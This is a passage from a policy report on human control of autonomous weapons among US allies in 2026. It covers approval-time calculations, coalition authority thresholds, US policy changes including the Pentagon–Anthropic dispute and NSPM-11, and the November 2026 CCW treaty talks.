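where N is the number of drones, t the seconds per approval, v the drones' speed, D the distance at which the base detects them and d the distance by which it must have fired. Small changes make a large difference:

| Case | Seconds available | Approvals per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| The base must fire before the drones are 1 km away | 80 | 16 | 3 |
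| Each approval takes 10 seconds | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| The base detects the drones at 2.5 km | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 drones attack | 100 | 20 | 5 |

In this case, the defender can therefore meet a requirement that operators approve every engagement by adding operators or using a better radar. The requirement becomes impractical when the attacker can add drones more cheaply than the defender can add operators.

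Five seconds is also very little time for judgment. Horowitz and Kahn gave their respondents at least 7 seconds to identify a single aircraft, before they received any advice. At 7 seconds per decision, each operator could approve 14 engagements, so the base would need three operators.

A single operator could approve the drones as targets in four groups of ten in 20 seconds, or take 25 seconds to study each group. The main danger is that a friendly aircraft might be flying among them. Since the attacking drones carry no people, even a government with strict rules might accept group approval, provided the base had first confirmed that no friendly or civilian aircraft were in the airspace. It would have much less reason to accept group approval of 40 trucks on a road.

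### Whose threshold applies

Now suppose the base's radar belongs to a country that requires approval of each engagement, and its guns to a country that allows automatic fire inside an approved zone. A general from a third country commands the base. The allies could follow one of three rules:

| Whose rule applies | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon owner's | Each government controls its own weapons | The radar's owner helps with attacks that its own rules forbid |
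| The commander's | The whole force follows one rule | A commander can tighten a national rule but has no authority to loosen it |
| The strictest | No ally takes part in an attack that its rules forbid | One government can slow down everyone's defence |

Oktenli proposes that, before allies field a shared system, each declare its authority threshold in a form that software can read. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold and log which one it applied, and allies could use it to rehearse their disagreements in exercises.

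It isn't always clear which threshold is strictest. One ally might require approval of each target but set no limit on area, while another lets the weapon choose its targets inside a two-kilometre square for ten minutes. The system could apply both sets of conditions, and software can easily do this for limits on distance and time. But if each country insists on approval by its own officer, the 40 drones need 80 approvals and the base needs four operators instead of two.

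The allies would also have to decide whose thresholds apply. If those of every country on a NATO network applied, the most cautious of 32 governments would set the rule for all of them. Applying only those of the countries that contribute to a particular strike would be more reasonable, but the network would then have to track where each piece of data came from. The network could also drop the strict country's radar data whenever another sensor had seen the same drones. Each country would then keep to its own rule, but the strict country's radar would do less to protect that country's soldiers at the base.

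Secrecy about rules of engagement is a serious obstacle. A country's computer could answer only yes or no to each proposed strike, as a red card holder does, but whoever runs the network could work out the rule from enough answers. If the secret limit is a distance between zero and 5 kilometres, each well-chosen question halves the possible range, so ten questions locate the limit to within 5 metres. Governments could reveal less by declaring only a broad category, such as "approval for each target" or "approval for an area".

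An enemy that discovered the thresholds could exploit them. Because each engagement needs approval, adding 40 cheap decoys to the 40 drones would double the number of operators the base needs. The enemy could also jam the link that carries the approvals, which would protect the attackers if the guns hold fire without an answer, or remove the human from the decision if they fire anyway. A forged declaration could be just as damaging, because one false and very strict threshold would stop every gun on the network from firing. The network would therefore have to verify the origin of each declaration.

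Comparing the thresholds would take a computer a fraction of a second, so nearly all the delay in Oktenli's scheme would come from waiting for people. As with red cards, that delay is easier to accept in offensive strikes than in air defence. Allies might therefore do better to use the strictest rule for offensive strikes and let the weapon owner's rule govern defence within a small, agreed zone. If the strictest rule applied everywhere, countries with looser rules might keep their best weapons off the shared network, much as the United States ran its stealth missions over Kosovo through a separate channel.

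The log would record which threshold the system applied, but governments would still have to decide in the same agreement who is accountable for a mistaken strike. Rehearsals are the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because countries could practise with invented thresholds and keep their real ones secret.

### What a unit can do in 90 seconds

The Cove's article proposes procedures that Australian units could try while they wait for national doctrine. In its example of a 90-second decision, an ally's software recommends one of seven targets on a list with a confidence of 0.94, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to answer. The article offers five drafts:

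- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item.
- The unit flags a recommendation if the data behind the model are suspect or came from a partner, or if the model has changed recently.
- A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
- The legal adviser asks five standard questions, including whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike.
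- The unit reviews strikes that AI recommended and records what it did to verify them.

A unit can manage the delay for a single strike. With 30 seconds for five questions, the adviser has six seconds for each, which is enough for questions that the unit has prepared for. The first question is much harder because it asks whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. If the ally's software produced nearly all the evidence, the adviser can't find independent evidence in six seconds. The procedures would be useless against 40 drones unless the unit completed them before the attack and applied the answers to the whole raid.

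Reading out the confidence score could mislead people if nobody has tested what it means. A score of 0.94 is useful only if about 94 of every 100 recommendations with that score turn out to be right. Even then, a commander who hears that score for all seven targets on the list may not realize that, if the errors are independent, there is a 35 percent chance that at least one target is wrong.

These procedures need less disclosure than Oktenli's scheme, since a unit can use them without showing its rules to anyone. An enemy could still delay a strike by parking a missile launcher beside an apartment block, because the added risk to civilians would trigger the requirement for a second approval. But a second look is most valuable in that situation, so the delay would often be justified.

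The Cove article also recommends that Australia's defence department publish a table of standards covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI. That makes 45 combinations, all of which the article leaves for the department to fill in. Some of the drafts depend on information that only an ally has. For example, an Australian officer can't flag a recently updated model unless the country that supplied it reports the update before the shift begins.

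## The change in United States policy in 2026 and the allied response

The United States is usually the supplier, and most other allies connect to its systems. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed AI companies to let the military use their products for any lawful purpose, ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 and announced a new command for drones and other autonomous systems. Meanwhile, a Senate committee proposed firmer requirements for human supervision than the directive's.

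### A company's limits on its own product

In January the Pentagon asked Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, for "unrestricted use" of its technology for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it opposed on principle, or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought AI was not yet reliable enough.

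According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon answered that the company's limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both subjects. Two rivals, OpenAI and xAI, accepted the Pentagon's terms. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

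In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for adversaries such as China. He issued separate designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, and Lin thought this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect because it concerned a separate law. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full appeals court to review the decision.

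Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

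The same disagreement could arise over an ally's limits. A network that holds fire until a German officer approves the target might also stop at a bad moment. American commanders who share Katsas's concern about suppliers may not want an ally's authority threshold in their software either. Henderson's distinction partly addresses this objection, because commanders can plan around a restriction declared beforehand more easily than they could around the unwritten caveats in Afghanistan.

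Anthropic's limit on weapons covered only fully autonomous ones, so it did not stop the military from using Claude to help analyse targets, which the Brennan Center says the military was doing.

"Lawful" can also mean different things in different countries. Germany, unlike the United States, holds that the law already requires meaningful human control. A company that agreed to "all lawful purposes" in both countries might therefore have to refuse the German military something it provided to the American one. In the United States, the main rules specific to autonomous weapons are in Pentagon policy, which the president ordered rewritten in June.

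### What the June memorandum orders

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* connects this clause to the Anthropic dispute and notes that it applies even if a company has safety concerns. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant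 waivers of up to a year.

European governments would like similar protection for the American software they buy. They could ask an American company to promise not to switch off their systems, but that promise would not bind the US government, which restricted Ukraine's use of Storm Shadow missiles.

The memorandum mentions allies only once, in an order to the State Department to plan how to work with them against threats from foreign AI. It calls for interoperability only among American agencies.

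### Waiting for the new directive

The Pentagon had apparently not published a new directive by early December 2026. It may have finished one without releasing it, and NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex. Without a public text, allies cannot compare the new rules with the 2023 version line by line. They can, however, compare the 2023 version with what the memorandum requires:

| Subject | 2023 directive | NSPM-11 | What the rewrite might do |
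|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Respect for the chain of command, with no mention of human judgment | Keep the old phrase or rely more on commanders' responsibility |
| Control during use | A weapon that can't finish within its limits must stop or ask for input | AI must be "controllable", so that people can monitor and correct it | Require a way to supervise weapons after launch |
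| Approval | Two senior reviews, unless the weapon is exempt | Remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment | Shorten the reviews or exempt more weapons |
| Testing | "Sufficient confidence" that the weapon works | "Rigorous" testing, with standard methods due within 120 days | Make tests more uniform, though possibly secret |
| Revision | No yearly review | Review every year | Change more often |

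The requirement for controllable AI could make American policy stricter. An officer cannot monitor or correct a loitering munition that has no radio link, so a literal reading would rule it out. But the munition would remain acceptable if officials applied the requirement to the whole programme, by studying the results of many strikes and correcting the software before the next strike.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so software cannot be part of it. But like the 2023 Political Declaration, it would still allow a munition to select its own targets if a commander ordered the launch.

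The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop, but American officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in June that the directive "maintains" that a human operator "has always been in the loop". CNN received the same statement. President Trump also told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America. If the Pentagon wrote these assurances into the new directive, the American rule would move much closer to Germany's. Until then, an ally planning a joint operation should rely on the directive's text rather than on what officials say about it.

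Outside experts disagree about where the rewrite will lead. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) expects it may relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while "retaining" a human in the loop for lethal ones, but the current directive does not require one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. He was therefore less concerned about the rewrite, and thought Congress should protect the human role in law. CSIS wants the rules to treat the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself, which could bring software like Maven under the senior reviews.

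A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rushed update posed to American troops and allies. Gallego warned that the United States could lose access to other countries' bases or airspace after an incident. Allies have used this kind of leverage before, as Britain did over American bombers during the Kosovo war. But a host government could use it over autonomy only if it knew which weapons were on its soil and what they could do. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

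Yearly reviews can help policy keep up with new technology, which Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS could make a policy outdated within six months. The Pentagon noted in 2023 that it already had to reissue its directives periodically, yet the first major revision of this directive came more than ten years after it was issued.

But frequent changes would make it harder for allies to build a NATO standard around the American rules. The United States could revise its directive before some allies had ratified and implemented a STANAG based on the previous version.

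### A new command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each armed service would also set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Service authorities let the Army and Navy, for example, buy their own equipment and train their own people.

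The command needs legislation, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets these dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
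| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach an initial operating capability |

If Congress doesn't act, the memo notes, Hegseth can delegate powers that the department already has. The Pentagon had begun centralizing this work before the announcement. In July it put all unmanned and autonomous programmes under one manager, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

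A single headquarters could give allies one place to ask how an American drone behaves and which data format it uses. However, its mission statement in the memo covers American forces and industry and doesn't mention allies. It describes building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June, with interoperability and doctrine among its duties.

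Hegseth also wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt equipment together in fast cycles. This makes sense against an enemy who changes jamming methods every few weeks. But an ally that tested an American drone in spring might be operating alongside one with quite different software by summer.

### Whether projects follow the Pentagon's own guidelines

The US Government Accountability Office published a review of military AI on 14 October. It surveyed one official from each of ten of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. The ten include systems that identify targets on the battlefield and process surveillance, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

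GAO compared the projects with six tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The tenets call for, among other things, oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values". Most of the officials' teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six had identified risks in using the systems in the field.

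Ten projects are too few to show how common the problems are. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some projects were also at an early stage, so their teams may still have had time to fix the requirements.

Staffing is a clearer weakness. The Pentagon authorized ten positions in 2023 for the division that helps teach the guidelines, but had filled only three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. It agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify who oversees responsible AI, but had done neither by 22 October.

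Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Hegseth had given project teams little reason to treat them as binding. In a January speech, he argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

For allies, the uncertainty about monitoring is probably the most important finding. In 2021 the United States and the rest of NATO committed to testing AI throughout its life, but three officials could not confirm that anyone in the Pentagon would watch for a recognition model that begins to confuse trucks with tanks. NATO has no inspector who could have found this out, so its members learned it from an American auditor.

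### The Senate's requirements

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists what an autonomous weapon must have to make that judgment possible. The weapon would have to let operators supervise, stop and manually control it, and give them adequate monitoring data. It would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

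The draft would bar the military from using AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

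Democrats wrote most of this text, but the Republican majority accepted it into the bill. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and was not trying to stop it from building autonomous weapons.

NOTUS complained that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. That is partly right, because the draft specifies which controls a weapon must have but not when a person must use them. An operator could have a live video feed and a stop button and still let the munition choose every tank it attacks. The draft would still exclude some weapons that the Pentagon can now approve. A loitering munition without a radio link would probably not meet its requirements, because nobody could supervise or stop it after launch. A timer that ends the mission would not let an officer intervene, though the manufacturer might argue that it counts as a way to stop the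 weapon.

For an ally, a law would have the advantage of lasting longer than a directive, because an administration could not withdraw these requirements on its own. The first Trump administration acted alone when it withdrew the 2014 landmine pledge.

The records and the repository would be most useful after an accident. After the Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, British investigators could have used a record of the system's logic to learn much faster why it misidentified the aircraft as a missile. Reports of near misses might have revealed the fault earlier, but only if the United States had shared them with Britain.

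The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June. The committee's requirements take effect only if the Senate and the House pass the same text and the president signs it. Either chamber could still weaken or remove them.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Press reports citing American officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

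The Maven targeting system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours and reportedly used Claude at the time. This does not show that Maven or Claude chose the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

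It is also unclear whether the strike affected allied cooperation. If outdated data caused the strike, requiring a person to approve each target would not have been enough to prevent it, because that person would have seen the same wrong label. Allies that share a target database would need to know when someone last checked each entry and what evidence supports it.

### Whether allies follow or go their own way

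On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

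Allies most lack disclosure and independent checks for military AI. But Burnham's warning was about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the proposal concerns AI in general. Governments could sign it and still exempt their armed forces. The G20 is also an awkward place to write an allied standard, because Russia and China are members, while Poland, the Netherlands and most other NATO members take part only through the European Union.

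European military AI programmes still rely on American cloud services and software, so European governments that want to do without the United States need alternatives to these as well as their own drones. They would have to pay for the common drone software that ECFR proposes and agree on who certifies it.

Changes in American policy can affect allied practice even if no allied government changes its rules. Suppose the new directive lets American companies sell a munition that needs less supervision, and a European company needs two more years to build one with stricter controls. A government that fears a Russian attack next year may buy the American munition. Its officers might then use the American settings because they trained with them, much as Australian troops in coalitions reportedly follow their partners' standards.

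Allies have shown more independence in what they sign. Twenty-four NATO members endorsed the REAIM summit's recommendations on military AI without the United States. They did so after the February 2026 summit, but before Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk and Trump signed NSPM-11. NATO bought Maven earlier, in 2025. Allies can therefore sign stricter principles than the United States does and still buy American software, but these decisions are little evidence of how they will respond to the 2026 changes.

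For now, the United States probably has more influence over its allies' equipment than over their declarations. If it suddenly refused to support a system, or if a mistaken strike hit allied troops, Europeans would have a stronger reason to pay for their own software than new wording in a directive would give them.

The United States could also lead its allies to adopt a stricter standard. If the Senate committee's requirements became law, American manufacturers would have to build stop controls and target records into the autonomous weapons they sold to the Pentagon. They would have little reason to design a separate model without these functions for Norway or Japan. Each buyer would still need to confirm that the functions were switched on in its version and that its own investigators could read the records.

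## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to November 2026

An American law on stop controls and target records could spread those features through arms sales, but it wouldn't oblige other governments to require them, as a treaty could. Governments have discussed a treaty since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. In November 2026 the members agreed to work on an "instrument" on autonomous weapons until 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

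### From expert meetings to a draft

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Since 2017 national delegations have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Governments with very different policies could accept this principle, since it assigns responsibility without specifying when a person must decide.

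A review conference in 2021 ended without a deal on new rules. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021). France and Germany were by then promoting their two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Support for this approach has grown, but governments still disagree about which weapons to ban and which to regulate.

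In 2023 CCW members told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. They left open whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so diplomats called it the rolling text. It covered the definition of autonomous weapons, the application of international humanitarian law (IHL), prohibitions and regulations, other ways to ensure compliance, and accountability.

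Allies disagreed even about the definition of an autonomous weapon. Japan wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Britain argued that selecting a target includes identifying it. Under Japan's version, the rules might not cover a munition if an ally's drone had already identified the target vehicles. The United States, China, Israel and Russia wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most governments wanted to remove it.

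The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to describe the human role. It combined words from several allied formulas, and most governments endorsed it. But the United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance rather than existing legal requirements, while Germany thinks international humanitarian law already requires meaningful human control. A government that takes the American view could stop following this guidance unless a treaty made it binding.

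### How many countries signed the 2025 statement?

On 5 September 2025, Brazil delivered a joint statement calling the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Counts of the statement's signatories range from 39 to 46 because sources count different groups at different times.

In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Moyes (2025) listed 39 CCW members and three observers, countries that attend without being members. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) resubmitted the statement as a working paper. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined it, but Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed.

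| Source | Members | Observers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moyes, September | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Working paper, November | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| Stop Killer Robots, November | Not separated | Not separated | 46 |

The campaign's total of 46 equals the original 42 plus the four newcomers, so it apparently still includes Malawi and Samoa. Bruun and colleagues attribute the statement to 42 members in September, but they name the countries on the November list.

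Sixteen of the September signatories were NATO members, although Moyes counted 14, and Hungary became the 17th in November. The other 15 members, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Turkey, Poland and the Netherlands, did not sign. The Dutch may have stayed out because their own diplomat chaired the talks. Australia, Japan and South Korea did not sign either.

The statement refers only to "an instrument", although the Lieber Institute describes it as a call to negotiate a legally binding one. A government could therefore sign the statement and later support voluntary rules without contradicting itself.

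Moyes, writing for the campaign group Article 36, accused Britain of inconsistency. In May 2025 Britain had helped lead a statement calling the CCW "the international community's best opportunity" to make progress, but four months later it would not agree to start negotiations there. A government can prefer a forum and still think a draft needs work, but after more than ten years of talks, Britain would have been more persuasive if it had specified what was missing.

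### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country can block its resolutions on autonomous weapons. They create no legal duty, but they show where governments stand. Austria led all three:

| Adopted | New step | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report on governments' views | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
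| December 2025 | No new meetings, but a call to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

In 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Burundi and Israel in voting against the resolution. It was the only NATO member to do so. Poland and Turkey abstained, and every other member either voted yes or did not vote. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration helps explain the US reversal.

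On the same day, Poland and Turkey co-sponsored a separate resolution on military AI in general, which set up three days of informal discussions in Geneva. The United States opposed that resolution too. Poland and Turkey were evidently willing to disagree with the United States about discussing military AI, but not ready to endorse a text that pointed towards negotiations on autonomous weapons.

### The months before the review conference

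Disputes about procedure had already begun to disrupt the CCW. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, reported that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the number of countries in favour of negotiations nevertheless rose from over 40 to over 70 during the experts' session in March 2026, and the new supporters included a group of African states. Al-Monitor (2026) reported In den Bosch's warning that some governments might pursue a separate treaty if CCW members could not agree.

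The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Denmark, which had signed the 2025 statement, welcomed that the report's recommendations were not binding treaty text, according to a United Nations transcript. The statement's signatories therefore did not all want the same thing from negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 countries in favour of starting negotiations, including 70 CCW members, or 55 percent of the membership. That would have been enough to win a vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection could block the talks.

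On 22 October, 50 countries led by Ireland, and including France, Germany and Italy, asked the coming review conference for a strict negotiating mandate. Under it, negotiators would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW, by the end of the year. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarized a Guardian report.

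### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday, 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued in informal sessions to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

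Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support. The fullest account of what happened to it comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but the account records the wording at each stage:

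| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Would have started treaty negotiations |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Put both the negotiations and the treaty in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law | Limited new rules to cases "where appropriate" |
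| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | Removed the presumption of a treaty |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left legal force undecided |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Removed the negotiations, prohibitions and restrictions |

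Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate. Adopting it would have given the experts much the same task they had just finished.

Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous weapons, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The head of its delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted individual governments to impose their own controls. Diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

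Negotiators announced the result at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any member can therefore object at two points, when the GGE agrees on its text and when the CCW decides what to do with it.

### Where the allies stood

| Ally | Signed the 2025 statement? | Position in autumn 2026 |
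|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Yes | Co-sponsored the plan for a binding treaty within a year |
| Italy | Yes | Joined the October call for a negotiating mandate |
| France | Yes | Joined the October call, then proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Yes | Joined the October call, then backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Britain | No | Resisted binding rules |
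| Japan, South Korea and Turkey | No | Resisted binding rules |
| United States | No | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |

Accounts of the French and German positions conflict. Stanciuc, relaying Politico's report, attributes the more moderate positions in the table to France and Germany. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. The same summary describes European and NATO states in general as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol.

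The two governments may have changed position during the week. Friday night's text, with its binding and non-binding elements, closely resembled the French proposal, so Paris may have been looking for something Washington and Moscow could accept. Even the strongest supporters of a treaty, including Belgium, softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. This makes it hard to tell which concessions were tactical and which reflected what a government wanted.

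### A step forward or two more years of delay?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, Jurist reported. The consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Thöni expected the next two years to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones governments can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

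The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027, regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The wording gives the Swiss reading some support. In 2023 members asked only for "elements of an instrument", but they now want the instrument itself. The verb "elaborate" also doesn't rule out a treaty, since the General Assembly set up a committee in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and adopted one five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The CCW's experts don't know whether they are drafting law, and a government may accept a sentence in a voluntary guideline that it would reject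 in a treaty. Thöni's expectation about forbidden weapons also depends on goodwill, because Russia had the reference to prohibitions removed.

The critics are therefore right that the mandate guarantees very little. Their assumption that the two years will be wasted is less convincing, because a finished draft would be more useful than a list of elements to any countries that later wanted to negotiate without Russia.

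### Would a united alliance have won?

More allied support might have strengthened the case for a treaty, but it probably wouldn't have changed Saturday's result. By 2:00 the majority had already given up its demand that the instrument be binding, and Russia still wouldn't accept the word "negotiate". If its delegation really had no instructions to accept negotiations, American support for negotiations would not have been enough. Russia also doesn't seem to have worried much about isolation. In 2024, only Belarus and North Korea joined it in voting against the General Assembly's resolution.

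American support could have mattered earlier. The US proposal for five more years of talks made Russia's resistance look less unusual, and the majority spent much of Thursday and Friday making concessions to both countries. Without American objections, Russia would have taken much more of the blame for the result.

Allied unity helps supporters of a treaty only if Washington moves towards their position. The allies could have united behind the American proposal in November, but that would have given optional guidelines more support, and Belgium would have had to abandon the treaty it was sponsoring.

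### Does fighting alongside Americans change a government's position?

Britain is the best example of an ally that may favour the American position because of its military ties. The Lieber Institute links Britain's caution about new law to its close interoperability with American forces. Japan and South Korea, which also depend on American protection, resisted binding rules too.

Norway, Denmark, Germany and Italy connect their forces to American ones, yet all four signed the 2025 statement, as did more than half of NATO's members. No NATO member followed the United States when it switched its General Assembly vote from yes to no. Turkey resisted binding rules, but it has its own drone industry to protect. Poland fears a Russian attack and has just left the landmine treaty for that reason.

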